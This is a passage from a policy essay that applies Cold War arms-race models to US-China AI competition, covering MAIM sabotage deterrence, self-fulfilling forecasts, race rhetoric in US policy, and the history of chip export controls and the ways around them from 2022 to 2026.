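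*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) goes further than Wohlstetter and argues that American restraint was sometimes counterproductive. Kissinger had told the Senate that the ABM Treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy offensive missiles, but the Soviet build-up accelerated. The paper cites the American general William Odom, who concluded from a Soviet defence official's account that the treaty had allowed the Soviets considerably more offensive weapons than they would otherwise have had. One proposed reason is that the treaty saved the Soviets money they would have spent on missile defence.

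If that is right, the treaty is a real case of a negative slope. But the build-up that followed the treaty may have had other causes, and Trachtenberg and his co-authors stress that Soviet leaders had goals of their own. The US also multiplied its warheads while giving up a nationwide defence, so the episode is weak evidence of how Moscow would have responded to an overall reduction.

Opponents of restraint often quote Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Carter, who said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Taken literally, this describes a slope of zero with a large grievance term. US restraint then has no effect on the number of Soviet weapons, so the total number of weapons falls by whatever the US gives up. Restraint fails only if the aim is to keep up with the Soviet Union. People who disagree about restraint may therefore agree about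 the slope but want different outcomes.

### Causes at home and weak statistics

Domestic motives make slopes hard to measure. *The Origin of MIRV* shows that MIRV, the textbook example of a response to missile defence, began as a way to hit more targets with each missile. In 1961 and 1962, military planners found that they had more targets than missiles, and splitting each missile's payload solved the problem. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress that MIRV was originally meant to cover targets and that defeating a missile defence was a later use. McNamara liked MIRV partly because it let him refuse the armed services' requests for more missiles.

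The 1972 treaty was a rough test of whether MIRV was purely a response to Soviet missile defence. If it was, the US should have lost interest once the treaty limited that defence to almost nothing. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster had suggested that MIRV could be negotiable if the Soviets turned out not to be protecting their cities. But the Nixon administration never seriously considered giving it up. In Richardson's equations, arms come down as readily as they went up when the reason for them disappears, though a government may keep weapons that it has already tested and that its armed services value for other reasons.

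The physicist Herbert York thought MIRV would have arrived whatever officials decided, because several separate lines of engineering were leading to it. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this, arguing that engineers provided the means but officials had explicit reasons for wanting the weapon. If York was right, stopping one programme would only have shifted the work to another, whereas a ban could have worked if officials' demands drove the programme. Arms Control Wonk (2016) adds that the US could have monitored a ban on further flight tests without inspectors on Soviet soil.

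The statistical evidence for Richardson's model is weak too. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the unstable version of the model predicts. But Smith points out that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry were pushing up its own country's budget regardless of what the other side spent, or if both sides were reacting to a third. He reports that most surveys of later work find only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. Estimates change with the measure of spending and the other variables in the regression, so researchers can keep adjusting these choices until they get the result they expected.

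The military budgets of India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 showed more evidence of a steady action-reaction process than those of other rival pairs, but the relation seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. This is the problem Lucas described, that a reaction slope measured under one set of weapons and policies may not hold when those change.

Defenders of the model mostly accept these points and make more modest claims for it. Smith compares Richardson's equations to supply and demand curves, which help economists ask the right questions even when they can't predict a price. Richardson himself said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Arms Control Wonk grants that the superpowers weren't always in lockstep, but argues that they always competed and that each took steps to compensate for differences in their forces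 and timetables. Even critics accept that there was some interaction. War on the Rocks, for instance, objects only to treating action and reaction as the dominant factor in defence decisions.

Paul C. Warnke, one of the defenders and later Carter's chief arms control official, proposed learning the slope by experiment. His 1975 reply to Wohlstetter compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by his grandson Paul S. Warnke, describes the plan. The US would suspend many of its modernisation programmes and take further steps only if Moscow froze its own build-up. A government can start this way without knowing whether the slope is positive, as long as it can see the other side's response before waiting becomes harmful. Satellites could count Soviet silos. A government can count AI data centres too, but that gives little idea of what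 a rival is training inside them.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is the most direct attempt to apply Cold War deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the world with such a system, its rivals would sabotage the project first, and that no state would try because it would know this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

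*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing because it would slow both sides, whereas a state that races tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

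In Richardson's terms, a credible threat of sabotage makes each extra unit of effort harder to sustain, which raises the fatigue terms $a$ and $b$. With $k = l = 1.2$ and $a = b = g = h = 1$, the race runs away because $ab = 1$ is less than $kl = 1.44$. If the threat raises $a$ and $b$ to 1.5, $ab$ rises to 2.25 and each side's effort settles at about 3.3. If A then protects its projects so well that the threat no longer matters to it, $a$ falls back to 1. The race is then barely stable, with effort settling at about 45 for A and 37 for B. If B follows, the race runs away again. The figures are invented and deliberately close to the point of instability, but they show how protection on one side could undo most of the benefit for both.

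A state that wanted to continue its AI project could bury its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this infeasible, because construction would be slow and expensive and insiders or hackers could still reach the project. Burial does look like a poor response for those reasons. Better computer security is cheaper, and AI companies already want it to stop thieves from copying their models. It is hard to protect models from theft while leaving them open to sabotage, so projects may become harder to sabotage even if nobody is thinking about deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which it considers dangerously unstable.

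Hiding AI progress is probably cheaper still. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable arrangement would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal allows. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy is that governments can't be sure how far or how fast a competitor has advanced. A government that knows its rivals are watching for a particular sign of progress also has a strong reason to conceal it.

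It could also keep copies of its models and spare computing power at several sites, so that an attack on one would delay the project by weeks instead of ending it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. If sabotage only delays a project, the threat may not deter a government that expects an enormous prize. The essay also describes the proposed red lines, the points at which a project would justify an attack, as unclear and impossible to monitor.

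The worst response would be to strike early. A government that sees a rival burying or dispersing its projects knows that sabotage will be harder later, so it has a reason to attack now, perhaps on weak evidence. MIRVs created a similar pressure by giving an advantage to whoever fired first. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may struggle to identify its attacker and may not be able to retaliate effectively. A state could therefore blame the wrong rival for a sabotaged training run, or mistake a technical failure for an attack.

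Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are not advocating attacks, and the ABM Treaty offers them a partial answer to these worries. Under it, the superpowers preserved deterrence by agreeing to stay vulnerable, and AI powers could do something similar. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They think the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn it into a workable deterrent.

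That is a reasonable prediction about the states making the threats, but it is much weaker evidence that the states under threat will leave their projects exposed. The ABM Treaty limited defences because each side could count the other's sites, and even then the two sides kept competing by adding warheads, which the negotiators had not restricted. An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would have to cover software security, secret sites and spare copies, which are all easier to conceal than interceptor rockets. Without such an agreement, the targets have a strong motive to weaken the threat and several affordable ways to do it, and the cheapest of these also make it harder for anyone to know how close a dangerous project is to success.

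## Forecasts and talk of a race that change the race

Governments that can't see inside each other's AI projects have to act on forecasts and public claims about them, so a published prediction can change the conduct it describes. Publishing such a reflexive prediction is therefore an intervention, and rivals' responses can make it backfire, as they can a law or an export control.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a healthy bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank soon becomes insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. In another of his examples, two nations believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with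 "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Those who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right from the start, which Merton called a "reign of error".

In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. People who publish warnings usually hope their warnings will have this effect.

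### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem was fundamental because any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described. About thirty years later, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a model of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon replied with a model of elections the same year. They looked for a forecast that equals the outcome it causes.

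Suppose a rival government has a 0.2 chance of starting an all-out AI race if nobody publishes a forecast. If a respected forecaster publishes a probability $p$, the chance becomes $0.2 + 0.6p$, because the rival takes the forecast as a sign that others are about to race. A forecaster who publishes the private estimate of 0.2 raises the chance to 0.32, so the published forecast is too low. The only accurate public forecast is 0.5, the solution to $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$.

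Now suppose the forecast frightens the rival into caution, so that the chance is $0.8 - 0.6p$. Without a forecast it is 0.8. The only accurate public forecast is again 0.5. If the forecaster keeps publishing whatever chance the last forecast produced, both cases approach it:

| Round | Self-fulfilling: published → resulting chance | Self-defeating: published → resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 → 0.32 | 0.80 → 0.32 |
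| 2 | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.44 → 0.54 |

A forecaster who publishes 0.5 is perfectly accurate in both cases, even though publishing raised the risk by 30 percentage points in one and cut it by 30 in the other. We therefore can't judge from a good track record whether publishing did harm.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the general result from 1954. Let $R(P)$ be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes $P$. If $R$ is continuous and bounded, there is an accurate public forecast, one for which $R(P) = P$. When the forecast is a probability, the resulting chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it changes without jumps in between, the two must be equal somewhere.

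If a rival's response to a forecast changes abruptly, there may be no forecast that matches the behavior it produces. For example, if a rival always races when the forecast probability of its racing is below 0.5, and never races when it is 0.5 or above, every forecast is wrong. A government with a fixed trigger could behave like this. The problem is smaller with thousands of depositors or voters, because their triggers differ and the abrupt changes average out.

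Even if an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing $R$, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the rival in the first example gave the forecast only half as much weight, the chance would be $0.2 + 0.3p$ and the accurate forecast would fall to about 0.29. He also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do (such as depositors in a bank run), from "hermits", who do the opposite (such as drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam). Among trackers, the main obstacle to an accurate public forecast is that people may not believe it.

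Later results differ partly because they define accuracy differently. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses a newer standard from machine learning and proves that accurate prediction by that standard is always possible. He adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The 0.5 in the self-fulfilling case has the same problem.

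### When repeated forecasts settle down

Forecasters usually revise their forecasts as the world responds. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction*. In their simplest example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, its lending decisions change again, and so do the defaults.

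They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that arise when people act on it. Retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far outcomes move when the model changes. The lower limit on how strongly the penalty for errors curves around the best model is $\gamma$, and the upper limit on how fast the penalty's slope can change is $\beta$. Roughly, the world must not react too strongly to a change in the forecast. In the race example, with the usual squared-error penalty, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. The reaction is 0.6, so each revision leaves 60% of the previous gap between the forecast and the accurate value. With a reaction above 1, each revision could widen the gap, much as arms levels keep growing in Richardson's unstable race.

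A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge on the worst available one. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always provokes the same reaction. That is a strong assumption for governments, which may ignore one warning, regret it and overreact to the next. The strength of their reaction is then another relation that can shift in the way Lucas described.

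### How the race entered official argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later joined the White House, and WIRED traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to several officials, including him. This is fairly good evidence that the commission influenced policy, because it had made a specific proposal and one of its former staff helped carry out something close to it.

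Biden officials also gave the race as a motive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who heard in private that every move aimed to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". According to The Wire China, one reported aim of the controls was to secure a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

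The influence of individual forecasts is harder to establish. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. It appeared almost two years after the chip controls, so it cannot have inspired them. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people in policy circles were already taking up the ideas that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would keep a lasting advantage. The essay was widely read and may have spread these ideas further, but that doesn't show it changed any decision.

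*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the opposite argument, citing "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, to show how racing shortens the time for arms control and pushes governments towards coercion. The citation documents the scenario's influence on legal scholarship, but it doesn't show that the scenario influenced the US or Chinese government.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, but probably not in response, since it was his first day in office and R1 had only just appeared. A day later Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War", but he had made similar arguments for years. R1 did prompt fresh calls for deregulation, so it probably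 strengthened a campaign that was already under way.

By then, competition with China was a standard argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never took effect. Abiri notes that its supporters warned of losing the race without it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz argued in September that beating China should take priority over regulating AI. These statements don't show how politicians would have voted without the argument.

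An executive order from 2026 offers better evidence. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and it would have set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that he called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. Another possible reason for the delay, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), is that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

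Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June, with little of the planned ceremony, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order*. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Here the decision-maker himself named the race as his reason, which is stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates. It still doesn't prove that the race was the cause, because companies that wanted a lighter order had commercial motives and could use competition with China as a respectable argument. If that argument did account for the whole change in access, it reduced the government's time with each model by 60 days, under a scheme that developers could decline anyway.

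### Lower safety standards in the name of the race

Critics often call the race framing self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, DeepMind's former head of policy, did so in 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people tell him America must slow AI down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, neither country slows down and both predictions come true, even if each would have slowed down had it expected the other to.

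Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, claim that the fear of falling behind China may cause the US to fall behind. No government or international body has agreed on risk thresholds for AI, the levels of danger above which an engineer must act before a system can go into use. AI companies and some safety organisations have instead set looser standards of their own, citing the race and speculative catastrophes. Khlaaf and West argue that if the armed forces then adopt unreliable models quickly, adversaries can exploit the flaws, leaving the US weaker against China.

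Khlaaf and West contrast this with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

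The comparison supports their view that a country can keep strict standards while competing. But it also means that an arms race doesn't lower standards by itself, so something else must explain why it would lower them for AI, perhaps the influence of companies that sell the systems. The last step in the argument is the least certain, because an unreliable military model weakens the US relative to China only if China is more careful, or if the failures harm the US more than the delay from stricter testing would have.

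Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and moving faster without them makes the country safer on balance.

He disputes all three. He argues that a lead would not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On security, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and misinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the means of making biological weapons, and eventually to result in companies deploying AGI that nobody can control.

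His evidence on innovation is the easiest to question because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt to emissions standards, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The point about short-lived leads is stronger. If capabilities spread within months, there is less reason to sacrifice safety for a lead, but one country can also achieve less by regulating alone, because American rules can't keep a dangerous capability away from people who download a Chinese open-weight model.

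### How large a lead is enough

In an essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asks what lead over China would make Washington comfortable with slowing down. Supporters of a slowdown, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, say that the US can slow only by as much as its lead allows. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that tighter export controls would widen the lead and make slowing down easier. When she asked them how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

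Qian thinks the lead officials feel they need depends more on perceived threats than on measured gaps. They fear that China's engineers, electricity and data, and how widely its companies sell and spread AI, will produce a sudden advance or outweigh an American lead in the best models. She finds most of these fears exaggerated or irrelevant. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

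Suppose, for example, that the American lead is 6 months and officials would accept a slowdown once it reaches 8. Chip controls widen the lead to 9 months, as intended, but an impressive Chinese release convinces officials that they need 12, so the slowdown that was meant to follow doesn't happen.

Officials' statements show some sign of this. In clips from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the US "cannot lose" the AI arms race. The two statements are compatible, but a substantial lead has not ended the talk of a race.

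But conversations on one trip are weak evidence about a whole government. Some of the worry is also reasonable, because benchmarks only measure models that evaluators can test, and a rival may have better ones in secret. Robert McNamara's planners had the same problem with Soviet missiles. A government that prepares for the worst plausible case will always want a larger lead than the measured gap suggests, and unless it decides in advance how large a lead it needs, no lead will be enough.

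### The case that the race is real

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, begins as a false belief. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction. He says that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Transformer's article takes a similar view, but it isn't independent confirmation because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

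The competition would probably exist whatever Americans said about it. China's 2017 plan came before most of the American alarm. An essay from the Lowy Institute describes Chinese efforts as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, though its author doubts that the contest has a clear finish line. The Rhodium Group traces the escalation to US technology controls and China's countermoves, which would give each side reasons to respond even if politicians stopped using the word "race". If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies were already racing each other for customers and prestige, so talk about China may have affected regulation more than how fast the companies work.

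Staying silent about danger also affects what people do. In the self-defeating example above, a forecaster who says nothing leaves the risk at 0.8, when an accurate public forecast would have cut it to 0.5. Companies see their own progress and governments make secret estimates, so a forecaster's silence may leave only the public uninformed. Warnings can also lead to safety measures. Fortune reported that the push for the government to vet powerful models followed growing concern in the banking industry and elsewhere. Such concern probably helped produce the 2026 order, though worries about China may have helped weaken it.

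The same forecast that superintelligence is near and dangerous gives a cautious reader a reason to slow down and an ambitious reader a reason to get there first. Forecasters have some influence over which response they encourage, for instance by explaining whether the winner of a race could control what it built.

### Telling a cause from a description

The formula used earlier doesn't show whether a forecast caused a race or only correctly predicted it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast as a pull on an underlying probability. If that probability is 0.5 and the pull has strength 0.6, the chance of a race after a forecast of $p$ is again $0.2 + 0.6p$. But in this version the chance without any forecast is 0.5, so an accurate forecast, which is also 0.5, changes nothing. In the earlier version the same forecast raised the chance from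 0.2 to 0.5. The two versions differ in what the rival would have believed and done if nobody had published a forecast.

If a rival had committed money and ordered chips before a forecast appeared, the forecast didn't cause those decisions. Private documents are better evidence of a forecast's influence than speeches, since politicians can cite a race to justify what they already wanted to do. A planning paper that attributes a budget increase to a particular American forecast would be strong evidence, especially if similar agencies that hadn't seen the forecast left their budgets unchanged.

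Merton suggested another test. White unionists in his time excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of them with few jobs except those of workers on strike. He noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries whose unions admitted Black workers, which would not have happened if the unionists' belief had been right. The equivalent for AI would be a period in which American leaders stopped talking about a race while chip supplies and commercial pressure stayed the same. If Chinese effort slackened, the talk had been part of the cause. There has been no clean case, because the talk and the chip controls grew together, and a Chinese company that hurries to replace American chips may be responding only to the controls.

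The evidence from China is suggestive at most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold, but that is a prediction. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, but the reason he gave for joining was that other companies would build such models, and end his career, whether or not he took part. He was responding to what competitors were doing, and could have reached the same conclusion without reading any American forecast.

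## US chip export controls and China's countermoves, 2022 to 2026

The US has revised its chip controls on China almost every year since October 2022, often because someone had found a way around the previous version. Nvidia redesigned its products, smugglers and data-centre owners brought in chips or computing power through third countries, Chinese AI companies learned to manage with less, and Beijing retaliated. These responses have taken anywhere from weeks to years.

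### Chips built to the threshold

Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's connections to other chips, which kept it below the October 2022 rule's limit on connection speed. It then made the H800 the same way from the newer and much faster H100. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast, which slows training when thousands of chips work on one model.

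In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The new limit of 4,800 restricted both the A800 and the H800.

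If BIS had only set a limit per chip, Nvidia could have sold many small chips for customers to join together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule also covered a lower tier of chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS wanted to catch chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

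Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was about 1% below the threshold in the first pair of limits.

| Chip | TPP | How it stayed outside the rule | Washington's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Slower connections | Dropped the connection test, October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Slower connections | Dropped the connection test, October 2023 |
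| H20 | 2,368 | TPP just under 2,400, density under 3.2 | Required a licence, April 2025 |

The H20 was slow at calculation but had faster memory than the H100, and the 2023 limits didn't cover memory speed. A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A chip with fast memory can therefore run a finished model well even if it is poor at training one. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with the same memory or connection speed, and that it expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

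Nvidia redesigned its chips quickly by weakening products it already had. The A800 was in production within weeks of the first rule, and the H20 was on sale within months of the second. The US government restricted the A800 about a year after the first rule and the H20 about a year and a half after the second. Chinese customers could buy the chips legally in the meantime.

### Reversals on the H20 and H200

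In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, about 6.7 times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked eight months earlier.

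The formal rule, BIS (2026), allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so this time the government set the limit just above an existing product. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the US, an outside laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and the US charged a 25% tariff on H200s that passed through the country.

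Nvidia had lobbied for this with an argument about strategic responses, that a ban helps Chinese chip makers. But Beijing also wanted to help those chip makers, so it restricted imports of the H200 and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

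On 17 November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation and announced that it was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the previous week. As of December 2026, the US government will consider licences for the H200, but Nvidia isn't selling it to China. The newer Blackwell chips remain banned, although Trump has suggested allowing them in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

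In less than two years, Washington banned sales of an Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again and then allowed sales of a much better chip, after which Beijing held up deliveries and Nvidia withdrew. By Lucas's reasoning about expectations, a Chinese company that relies on Nvidia has good reason to stockpile American chips and test Chinese ones even while sales are legal, because it can't expect the current policy to last.

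### Smuggling

C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced three routes by which banned Nvidia chips probably reach China. In one, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. In another, traders diverted 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

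The third route involves a single company, Megaspeed, based in Singapore. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS found that its hidden owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. If even a tenth of its imports went to China, that hardware would be worth about 30 times as much as everything C4ADS documented on the first two routes. C4ADS's small totals are therefore good evidence that smuggling happens, but not of its scale. The university purchases work out at about $30,000 a chip, which suggests that the price was not ruinous for the buyers.

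Smuggling was illegal from the start, so stopping it depends on enforcement, which has been slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal inquiry.

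In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries beyond China, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Malaysia and Thailand were not among them, and chip shipments to Malaysia surged. The Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft rule for the two countries in July 2025, but the final version took another 16 months.

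### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad sends its data and programs to a data centre over the internet and downloads the finished model. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipping them there don't apply. The company can also rent better chips than it could legally buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that in November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. DePue's statement doesn't establish whether they rented the chips or smuggled them.

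The 2023 revision had closed a similar gap by applying the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid it by buying advanced chips through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that guidance from June 2026 confirmed this rule still applied. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

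The 2023 rule prohibited exports "for an entity" based in China but, according to an article in The National Law Review (2026), did not expressly state whether this covered computing delivered over the internet. That gap stayed open for about three years. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Chinese customers could rent computing quickly wherever a data centre had spare capacity, but new sites take longer to build, and customers depend on foreign owners who can lose access to American chips.

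### Chinese chips and foreign factories

Replacing Nvidia altogether is China's slowest and most expensive response. In May 2024 the Chinese government and state banks put about $47 billion into the third round of a national chip fund. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also work as a subsidy, because they steer buyers who might otherwise have chosen American chips to Huawei and other Chinese chip makers.

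The US government had some warning of this. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about one-sided controls that disadvantage American products.

In December 2024 the United States targeted Huawei's substitutes for Nvidia chips by restricting high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its development of a domestic chip industry. Such a control can reduce Huawei's output long before Huawei can match Nvidia, but it also gives China a reason to make its own memory.

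A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a factory abroad to make it. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, even though American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is adequate evidence that it isn't. The rule makes it harder to get chips this way, but its effect depends on factories learning who their customers really are.

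### Getting more from weaker chips

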